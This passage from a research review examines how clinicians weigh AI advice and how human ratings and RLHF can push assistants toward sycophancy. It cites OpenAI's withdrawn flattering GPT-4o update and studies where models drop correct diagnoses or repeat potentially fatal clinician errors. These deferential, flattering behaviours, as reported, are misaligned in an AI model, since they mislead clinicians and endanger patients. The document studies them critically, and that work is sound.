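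When a clinician and a program use some of the same information, the harm from counting it twice depends on how much overlaps and how capable the program is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already includes the key test results. In their mathematical model, a person who neglects overlap still benefits from an AI that mostly contributes new information. At intermediate levels of overlap, a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and only a sufficiently capable one makes up for the double counting. When overlap is high, either the person or the AI alone does better than the person with the AI's help.

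A later model by the same group, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), also allows for distrust. In this model, if people ignore the overlap between their evidence and the AI's and give the AI full weight, a more capable AI can make them less accurate once they already have more than half of its evidence. If they give the AI about a quarter of the proper weight, this can happen only once they have more than about 86% of its evidence. Training clinicians to trust a program more could therefore make them less accurate unless they also learn to allow for the evidence they share with it.

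When a conversational assistant repeats the clinician's own diagnoses, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, its evidence could overlap especially heavily with the clinician's, because the repetition adds little or no new information.

### How firm the estimates are

The evidence that radiologists neglect overlap seems firmer than the evidence that they underweight the AI relative to themselves. Radiologists' stated probabilities averaged 23%, but the experts judged only about 15% of the findings to be present. To correct for this in one check, Agarwal and colleagues replaced each radiologist's unaided probability with the frequency at which the experts found disease at that level. The version with neglect of overlap still fitted best, but *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64.

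With those weights, radiologists relied too little on both sources but treated them almost equally. The doctor in the worked case would reach 62% rather than 35%, and would say yes. So how much of the apparent automation neglect is about the AI depends on whether researchers take the radiologists' own probabilities at face value.

The experts' consensus is another source of uncertainty. A panel is a reasonable substitute for a definitive test, since many chest findings have none and doctors order follow-up only for some patients. But the result that the program beat 78% of radiologists depends on this panel. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgment of the other participants as the standard instead, the program beat only 43 to 48% of radiologists. That standard may favour the participants, because they could share the same mistakes. But if the original panel favoured the program,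 the formula overstates the strength of the program's evidence, and radiologists were right to discount some of it.

The program was a 2019 image classifier that listed probabilities without giving reasons. The cases were historical, so no patient was at risk, and the radiologists used sliders instead of writing a report. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients, which suggests they took the task seriously. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to generative AI.

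Kong and colleagues found similar underweighting of language models among people who were not clinicians. They analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, and estimated that these people gave the AI 0.285 of the proper weight. The AI still raised their accuracy by 21 points. People can thus benefit greatly from an AI they underweight if it is much more accurate than they are.

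The formula may also fit some kinds of advice poorly. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". Under the formula, a person's probability estimate should change most when they are unsure. These participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. Two other updating rules predicted their answers better. The values of *b* and *d* from the X-ray experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how clinicians respond to a program that gives only a yes or no.

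### Danish doctors and urinary infections

Huang and colleagues tested whether doctors give the same evidence different weight depending on its source, which the radiology experiment did not do. The participants were 372 family doctors from 21.5% of Denmark's primary care clinics. Each doctor read six invented cases of suspected urinary infection, estimated the chance of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result and answered again.

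For a random half of the doctors, the result came from a dipstick, a quick urine test they use routinely. For the others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that combined the dipstick result with the patient's medical records. Huang and colleagues told both groups that the result would be positive in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so a doctor who followed Bayes' rule would have responded identically to both sources.

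Doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and 10.9 points after an AI result, or 41% less. Of those who saw the AI result, 34% largely ignored it, changing their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. Only 7% of the dipstick group did the same.

The doctors who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used less technology, such as video consultations, but their prescribing was no better or worse by the available measures. When asked what they had considered, they were more likely to mention distrusting the tool or not knowing how it worked. None mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark.

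Doctors also misjudged the relative strength of the AI's positive and negative results. The table converts the estimated weights into their effect on the odds.

| | Bayes' rule | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result multiplies the odds by | 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Negative result divides the odds by | 3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Doctors correctly treated a negative dipstick result as stronger evidence than a positive one, but they treated the AI tool's positive and negative results as equally strong. Even the doctors who did use the tool made this mistake, although they gave its positive results as much weight as positive dipstick results. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training explains the difference, since doctors learn that a negative result on this dipstick is good for ruling out infection. They had no such rule for the AI tool and could not work one out from the accuracy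 figures alone.

This mistake could lead to unnecessary antibiotics. After a negative result, doctors in the AI group prescribed antibiotics 31% more often than those in the dipstick group, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Doctors who had planned to prescribe were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (*p* = 0.037). These comparisons include doctors who ignored the AI, so the mistake probably doesn't explain all of the extra prescribing. The study cannot show which prescriptions were wrong, because the invented patients had no true diagnosis.

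In a second stage, the doctors saw a dipstick result and an AI result together, and the two always agreed. Huang and colleagues told half the doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, with a reminder on every screen, and told the rest that it had not. Doctors who knew about the overlap should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than the others, but both groups changed them by almost the same amount.

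Double counting also affected treatment. When patients had weak symptoms, doctors prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a positive dipstick as after an equally accurate positive AI result alone, even though the AI had already taken the dipstick into account.

These doctors were using an unfamiliar tool on hypothetical patients and could not learn from the results. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists reject AI less often as they gain experience and feedback. But it is unclear whether experience would stop double counting, since these doctors already knew the dipstick well and had a reminder of the overlap in front of them. More than three-quarters said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

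## Whether clinicians prefer advice that matches their own view

Clinicians may discount a computer's evidence regardless of what it shows, or mainly when it contradicts them. The congruence effect is the tendency to trust advice more, or rate it more highly, because it matches one's own judgment. This matters most when developers use clinicians' ratings to train assistants.

### Trust, ratings, confidence and future use

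Agreement between the advice and a clinician's own view could affect four things, which researchers often measure together. Trust is the clinician's belief that the source is reliable enough to act on. Rated quality is the score they give a particular piece of advice. Confidence is how sure they are of their own answer. Willingness to use the system again is whether they would choose to consult it about the next patient.

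How confident a doctor feels and how useful they find an assistant can change separately. A doctor may become more confident when an assistant repeats their diagnosis, but see no reason to consult it again because it added nothing. A doctor may also doubt an answer that contradicts their own, but rate it as useful because it named a disease worth ruling out.

Agreement raises confidence, as it did among the dermatologists in the 2020 melanoma survey. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found the same among 81 members of the public. Participants read a list of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses and then heard a recorded recommendation. The recording confirmed their choice half the time and contradicted it half the time, whatever they had picked. Confidence rose after confirmation, even though the agreement carried no information about the diagnosis.

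Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the advice contradicted them, so the fact that their confidence barely changed doesn't show that they ignored it. The second confidence rating applied to whichever diagnosis they ended up with, and someone who accepted the correction could be just as sure of the new answer.

### Psychologists and a mock triage system

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied trust in and acceptance of AI recommendations in mental health care. Their participants were mental health professionals and psychology students with a strong understanding of assessment and triage (deciding what care a patient needs and how urgently). Participants read a patient description, made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI system. The experiment compared groups of participants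 rather than the same person's reactions to several recommendations.

Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their diagnosis and professional intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that disagreed with their judgment. Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They think practitioners could catch faulty recommendations, but are less sure that an unbiased AI could correct practitioners' own biases.

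The trust result is more informative than the acceptance result. A psychologist who ignored the AI and kept their original diagnosis would appear to accept every matching recommendation and reject every conflicting one, so a gap in acceptance does not show that agreement made the advice more attractive. Trust ratings avoid this problem because a psychologist can keep their original diagnosis and still rate a conflicting recommendation as trustworthy.

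### Police officers and escape routes

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found a similar pattern outside medicine. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, officers chose between two locations for sealing off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one.

The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which location would fit their professional judgment. Officers expected cash-machine robbers, for example, to escape by motorway in a fast car, so a location near the motorway counted as matching. The system recommended either the matching or the conflicting location at random, sometimes with a short explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

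| Recommended location | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with officers' usual judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matches officers' usual judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations that matched their own view more than those that conflicted with it, by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations made no significant difference. Average trust in conflicting recommendations was also above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they describe officers as trusting only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

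The trust scale may account for part of the gap. One of its questions was whether the AI had given a correct recommendation, so an officer who preferred the other location would have to give a lower score to be consistent. But the researchers did not ask officers to choose a location before showing them the recommendation. Some officers probably disagreed with the location assumed to match their view, which would make the measured gap too small.

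Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, with odds about 28% higher for each extra point of trust, although the interval ran from 1% to 62%. This analysis relates following to trust, so it does not directly show how much more often officers followed advice that matched their own view.

Explanations may matter more when people judge a whole system. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used a simulated system to stage lung cancer and said they would be more willing to adopt it if it provided explanations. The sample was very small, and willingness to adopt a system differs from trust in a recommendation one disagrees with.

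*How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of real discussions in which caseworkers decided whether to intervene in families. When a risk score differed from their decision, caseworkers rarely changed the decision to fit the score. They tended to explain the difference by saying that the algorithm relied on historical data and did not account for context. These explanations could be rationalisations, but they could also be correct.

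### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

A competent clinician should usually trust advice more when it matches their own judgment, because agreement is evidence that the advice is right. Suppose a dermatologist correctly classifies 80 of every 100 skin lesions as melanoma or mole, a program correctly classifies 75, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they agree on 65 lesions and are right on 60 of those. On the 35 where they disagree, the dermatologist is right on 20 and the program on 15.

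The program's answer matches the dermatologist's for 65 lesions, and 60 of those answers (92%) are right. It conflicts for 35 lesions, and 15 of those answers (43%) are right. So even a dermatologist with no preference for agreement should trust the matching answers far more, although the program works the same way on every lesion. But the program's advice can correct a mistake only on the 15 lesions where it is right and the dermatologist is wrong.

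Agreement is also evidence of how accurate the program is in general. Suppose the dermatologist, who is right 80% of the time, thinks a new program is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. A good program would agree with the dermatologist in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a poor one in 56%. By Bayes' rule, a single agreement raises the chance that the program is good from 50% to 57%, and a disagreement lowers it to 37%.

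The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the clinician is:

| Clinician's own accuracy | Chance the program is good after one agreement | After one disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% |

More accurate clinicians have better reason to distrust a program that contradicts them. This could explain why the self-described experts in Bashkirova and Krpan's experiment were more sceptical of conflicting advice, if they were in fact more accurate. Neither that experiment nor the police study compared participants' trust with the trust their own accuracy would justify, so neither can show whether participants were biased or reasoning sensibly.

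Agreement is not good evidence that a program is reliable if the program's answer depends on the clinician's. Suppose a doctor tells a conversational assistant which of two diagnoses they suspect, and thinks it equally likely that the assistant judges independently with 90% accuracy or simply repeats the suggestion. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, an independent assistant would agree in 74% of cases and an echoing one in all of them. The chance that the assistant is independent drops from 50% to 43% after one agreement and to about 5% after ten in a row, so a doctor who trusts it more after each agreement is making a mistake.

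*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) concerns choices such as triage of critical casualties, where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer. Accuracy may not be the main issue in these decisions, and a clinician could reasonably prefer an adviser who weighs risks and benefits as they do, although that adviser would be less likely to make them reconsider.

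### X-ray advice labelled as human or AI

Clinicians do not necessarily act more often on advice they rate more highly. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

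For each case, physicians answered four questions on a seven-point scale: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of these four answers was their quality rating. They also gave a final diagnosis.

Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group, so there was no clear sign that radiologists relied less on the advice they rated lower. The correctness of the advice had a large effect on accuracy in both groups. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians really thought.

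Many physicians failed to reject wrong advice, whichever label it carried. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. Some might have made the same mistakes unaided, but the experiment had no group without advice to test this.

The ratings were also a poor guide to whether the advice was correct, especially among physicians who were not radiologists. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, but the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower.

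This experiment did not measure the congruence effect, because physicians saw the advice before forming their own judgment. Its ratings do show that physicians who agreed with the findings also tended to call them useful, trust the source and want to consult it again. The four questions had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of at least 0.89, which implies an average correlation of at least about 0.67 between pairs of questions. Because the answers were averaged, the ratings can't show whether agreement caused the approval or good advice led to both.

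### The follow-up with correct advice

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 223 physicians, using the same X-rays but only correct advice. Some of the advice included arrows pointing to the relevant area of the image. According to the abstract, physicians rated AI advice more highly, but in the detailed results there was practically no difference. Radiologists rated it 0.02 points higher and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower.

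The second experiment may not have repeated the lower ratings for AI-labelled advice because the AI no longer made mistakes. To check this, Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct advice without arrows in the two experiments. Human-labelled advice scored almost the same in both, at 5.28 and 5.26. AI-labelled advice scored 4.96 in the first experiment, where physicians also saw wrong advice, and 5.28 in the second.

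Other research has found that people forgive errors less readily in an AI than in a person, which would fit this pattern. Physicians were not told the true diagnoses, so they presumably had to disagree with advice to notice that it was wrong. A few disagreements may then have lowered their opinion of the AI even when it was right. However, the experiments took place two years apart with different volunteers, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single randomized experiment.

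In the follow-up, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis when the advice carried the AI label, although the advice was identical under both labels and they rated its quality no higher. Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists may expect an AI to examine an image differently from a human. If so, they would see its agreement as more independent, and therefore stronger, confirmation.

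### How physicians judge the reasoning of language models

Ratings of a conversational assistant could depend on much more than its final diagnosis. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had eight physicians and six language models work through nine cases by questioning a simulated patient. The researchers then made the answers more uniform in writing style. Another 37 physicians scored the answers on seven qualities and ranked them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 ranked highest overall, slightly ahead of senior specialists.

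"Perceived clinical acceptability", which covered whether a response seemed workable and safe in practice, was the quality most strongly linked to a high rank. It had a weight of 0.58 in the statistical model, compared with 0.36 for an accurate diagnosis and 0.18 for appropriate treatment. These weights are rough because several of the qualities overlapped heavily. Still, physicians appeared to reward something beyond a correct answer, and an assistant might seem more acceptable if it proposes what the physician would have done anyway.

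The researchers compared the physicians' scores with the models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a test based on real clinical cases. More accurate models generally received higher scores, but the gains seemed to shrink among the most accurate ones. With only six models, the shape of that relationship is very uncertain.

This study does not show whether physicians prefer advice that agrees with their own view. They saw a reference answer beside each response, so they could judge the response against that answer instead of their own first impression. They also evaluated finished case analyses and did not discuss their own patients with the models.

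Very few studies have measured how practising doctors rate conversational assistants that agree or disagree with them, and no experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested this directly. General users rate agreeable chatbots as better and more trustworthy, according to KevinMD's *How artificial intelligence sycophancy distorts clinical decision making* (2026), but doctors judging a diagnosis may react differently.

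Recent research has tested models more often than doctors. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) put nine models in the clinician's role and pressed a patient's wrong belief on them over three turns. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23% of cases, and in 32% when it closely resembled the correct diagnosis. These figures don't show whether doctors would rate models more highly for giving way.

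### How to isolate a preference for agreement

To find out whether doctors like agreement for its own sake, an experiment has to vary agreement while keeping accuracy the same. In one possible design, each doctor would choose a diagnosis from a list before consulting an assistant. Whenever the doctor was wrong, the assistant would randomly give either the same wrong diagnosis or a different wrong one. The researchers would then reveal the true diagnosis and ask the doctor to rate the assistant's answer and say whether they would use that assistant for the next patient.

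By then the doctor would know that the assistant had been wrong in either case, so a higher rating for the matching answer could not come from believing it was correct. The doctor might still rate it higher because the shared mistake seemed more reasonable. To check for this, other doctors who had not diagnosed the patient should rate how plausible each wrong answer was.

Researchers could also test this with treatment choices. They could select patients for whom an expert panel considers two treatments equally good, have each doctor choose one, and then disclose the panel's verdict. The assistant would recommend one of the two at random. If doctors accepted the verdict but still gave higher ratings to recommendations that matched their choice, they would be rewarding agreement itself.

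Asking doctors to rate advice both before and after they learn the true diagnosis would help to separate any liking for agreement from the reasonable inference that matching advice is more likely to be right. Both could raise the first rating, but the inference would have much less effect on the second. In ordinary practice, though, doctors often rate an answer before anyone knows the true diagnosis, so a developer who collects such ratings may reward agreement even if doctors have no bias in its favour.

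## Whether user ratings train assistants to agree

A doctor's rating of an answer affects later patients only if a developer uses it to build or choose an assistant. The argument that this makes assistants too agreeable has four premises:

1. Users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.
2. Developers use those ratings to train models or to choose between versions.
3. Models then agree more often, even with users who are wrong.
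4. The same happens when the users are clinicians.

If all four premises are true, clinical assistants are under rating pressure, meaning that the ratings themselves push them toward agreement. Each premise has some support, but the evidence comes from different models, users and tasks. No published study appears to have followed the whole process, from clinicians' ratings to the behaviour of a clinical assistant.

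### How people rate answers that agree with them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

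Participants rated the quality of approving replies 9 to 15% higher than that of disapproving ones. They also trusted the source's competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. These differences are consistent but modest. In the live conversations, approval raised the quality rating by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66).

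Participants who had talked to the approving chatbot also considered themselves 25% more in the right about the conflict than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter them. But participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so many of them may not have noticed when they were being flattered.

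The experiments compared approval with condemnation, which probably exaggerates the effect of agreement. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report instructing the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have rated it lower for being harsh rather than for disagreeing. The researchers did not include a neutral reply, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

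A doctor who is told that a rash is probably not eczema has less personally at stake than someone who is told that they treated a friend badly. The doctor may also want to be corrected, and a test may later show who was right. The experiments therefore support the premise for personal advice but are weak evidence about diagnosis.

Larger collections of ratings show a weaker preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections in which people had compared answers from language models. HH-RLHF contains the choices of crowdworkers whom the AI company Anthropic asked to pick the more helpful answer. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users who compare models on its website. Community Alignment contains the choices of people in five countries and is meant to capture differences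 in values. The researchers used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was sensible. When the user had made a correct factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate was about 14 percentage points higher than its loss rate in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

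The collections differ most on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. For these claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. High stakes roughly doubled the advantage of agreeable answers in Chatbot Arena but cut it by three-quarters in HH-RLHF. People do not reward mistaken agreement everywhere, so a developer can't assume either way whether doctors do.

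Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings favour agreement most when the rater also asked the question, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to think an answer repeating it is correct. The large advantage for agreement in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, fits this conjecture, though the collections differ in many other ways.

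A doctor who tells an assistant which diagnosis they suspect and then clicks thumbs-up is in the same position. Independent raters would be less likely to share the doctor's mistake, but they can also be misled. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

### How ratings reach a model

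In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user ratings had affected both the update's training and the decision to release it.

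During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

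User ratings can favour agreeable models even if the developer never uses the ratings for training. Suppose a company builds five versions of an assistant without user ratings, gives each to a few hundred doctors, and sells the one they rate highest. If the doctors prefer assistants that agree with them, the company will tend to pick an agreeable version.

OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs-up data mattered. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and offered only an early assessment of the cause. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

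The episode also shows that a developer can act against rating pressure. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release and reversed the update within days. User complaints can thus count against an agreeable model even when it did well in a small trial. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models with behaviour problems, even if their user ratings are good.

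ChatGPT is a consumer product, so we can't tell from the episode what developers of clinical assistants do with doctors' ratings. But some clinical assistants are general-purpose models with special instructions, like the version of GPT-4 in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Ratings from the general public could make such an assistant too agreeable, even if no doctor had rated it.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

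Developers need a way to turn people's choices between answers into a score for each answer. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

chance of preferring the agreeing answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Here the gap is the score of the agreeing answer minus that of the correcting answer, and exp is the exponential function. People choose each answer half the time if the gap is 0, and choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time if it is 0.5. A reward model trained on choices that favor the agreeing answer 62% of the time will score that answer 0.5 higher than the correcting one.

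In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira and colleagues use the known result that training that works perfectly multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

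Suppose that a user is wrong, that all agreeing answers have the same score, and that all correcting answers score 0.5 less. The odds of agreeing then change by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × gap)

An assistant that wrongly agrees in 30% of such cases before training has odds of agreeing of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If β is 2, training multiplies these odds by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, which gives 1.16. (Some authors divide by 1/β instead, writing this factor as exp(0.5 / 0.5).) Odds of 1.16 correspond to a chance of about 54%, so after training the assistant agrees with mistaken users more often than it corrects them.

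The raters in this example chose the correcting answer 38% of the time, so they did not overwhelmingly prefer agreement. But training favours whichever answer scores higher, rather than matching the proportions in which people chose. The stronger the training, the more a slight preference affects the result. The table applies the rule to different preferences and training strengths.

| How often raters choose the agreeing answer | Gap | Wrong agreement after weak training (β = 1) | Medium (β = 2) | Strong (β = 4) |
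|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| 59% | 0.36 | 38% | 47% | 64% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| 38% | −0.5 | 21% | 14% | 5% |

The 59% and 52% rows use the shares from the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. These rows are only illustrations, because the shares cover correct claims as well as wrong ones, and the answers people compared also differed in other ways.

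The last row describes raters who usually prefer to be corrected. With these raters, the same training makes the assistant agree with mistaken users less often. Raters' liking for agreement therefore makes a model more sycophantic only when it outweighs their liking for accuracy.

Suppose that agreement adds 0.5 to an answer's score. If the raters are experts who usually recognise the right answer, accuracy might add 0.8. The gap is then −0.3, and with β at 2, the rate of wrong agreement falls from 30% to 19%. If the raters often can't tell which answer is right, accuracy might add only 0.2. The gap is then +0.3, and the rate rises from 30% to 44%.

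Training an assistant on clinicians' ratings could make it more or less accurate, depending on how well the clinicians recognise mistakes. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists' ratings distinguished correct from incorrect advice better than other physicians' did. Training on specialists' ratings might teach an assistant to correct errors in their field, while ratings from doctors outside it would reward accuracy less.

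The effect of training also depends on how often the model wrongly agreed beforehand. If an assistant had wrongly agreed in only 1% of cases, the training that raised the other assistant's rate from 30% to 54% would raise this one's to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost vanishes when a model already assigns high probability to the right answer, whatever the user believes. The risk is greatest in cases where the model is uncertain, which are also cases where a doctor is likely to need a second opinion.

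In practice, agreeing answers vary in score, and a few may score extremely well, for example because they are unusually persuasive. Strong training on these scores can then make a model more agreeable even if correcting answers score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on general-knowledge questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average for about 30 to 40% of the questions.

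The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When the reward model favoured endorsement, choosing from more answers increased the share of kept answers that endorsed the mistake, and when it favoured correction, the share fell. A model also endorsed more mistakes overall after RLHF than before it, although the reward model had favoured correction on most questions.

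*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes a similar test on the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Stronger optimisation against it increased some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes. Together, these experiments show that training on human preferences can make a model more or less sycophantic. None of them used ratings from clinicians.

### Whether models give way to clinicians

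Medical studies have mostly tested whether existing models defer to clinicians, rather than whether clinicians' ratings cause that deference. The most detailed is the test by Lopez and colleagues described earlier. The researchers simulated a clinician who had missed the diagnosis by deleting it from an expert's list of possible diagnoses and replacing the expert's proposed next steps with plausible mistakes.

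The drop in how often the models listed the correct diagnosis averaged 5.4 percentage points and ranged from practically nothing for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. It was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. The simulated clinician had failed to mention the correct diagnosis but had not argued against it.

An expert's input added 20.4 points, so by this measure, letting the assistant see the clinician's reasoning would help on average if more than about one clinician in five had listed the correct diagnosis (5.4 / 25.8 = 21%). Real clinicians usually do better than that. Lopez and colleagues also reviewed 92 sets of answers from physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and classed 25 as lacking both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it.

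An assistant that sees the clinician's reasoning could appear more accurate on average, yet catch fewer of the clinician's mistakes. Its accuracy improves when the clinician has already thought of the correct diagnosis, partly because the model just repeats the clinician's list, but drops when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs the assistant to mention it.

The models also repeated mistaken suggestions for the next step that other clinicians had rated potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts at each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these suggestions at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%.

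Models respond differently when a clinician gives reasons. When a simulated clinician favored a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases if the clinician gave reasons and 17% if not. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 43% of cases with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that some models may examine a claim more critically when it comes with reasons, but treat a bare assertion as expert judgment.

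In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions like those in American medical licensing exams. They included an answer that supposedly came from a clinician, and varied the clinician's stated role. When that answer differed from the model's own, GPT-4o adopted it 2.0% of the time if it came from a medical student and 12.8% if it came from a specialist. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%.

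Giving a specialist's opinion more weight can be reasonable, since specialists are more often right. When told that a clinician had given nine correct answers out of nine, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 70% of its own mistakes when the clinician was right and abandoned only 11% of its correct answers when the clinician was wrong. But the models could not check these claims. GPT-4o was also more easily persuaded by a physician from the United States than by one from Cameroon who gave the same answer.

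Invented explanations misled the models more than clinicians' titles did. When the clinician supported a wrong answer with a plausible but invented explanation, models abandoned about 30% of their correct answers. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its mistakes when a medical student gave a sound explanation, compared with 36% when a specialist gave no explanation. The models therefore responded to the content of an argument, but often failed to detect when it was false.

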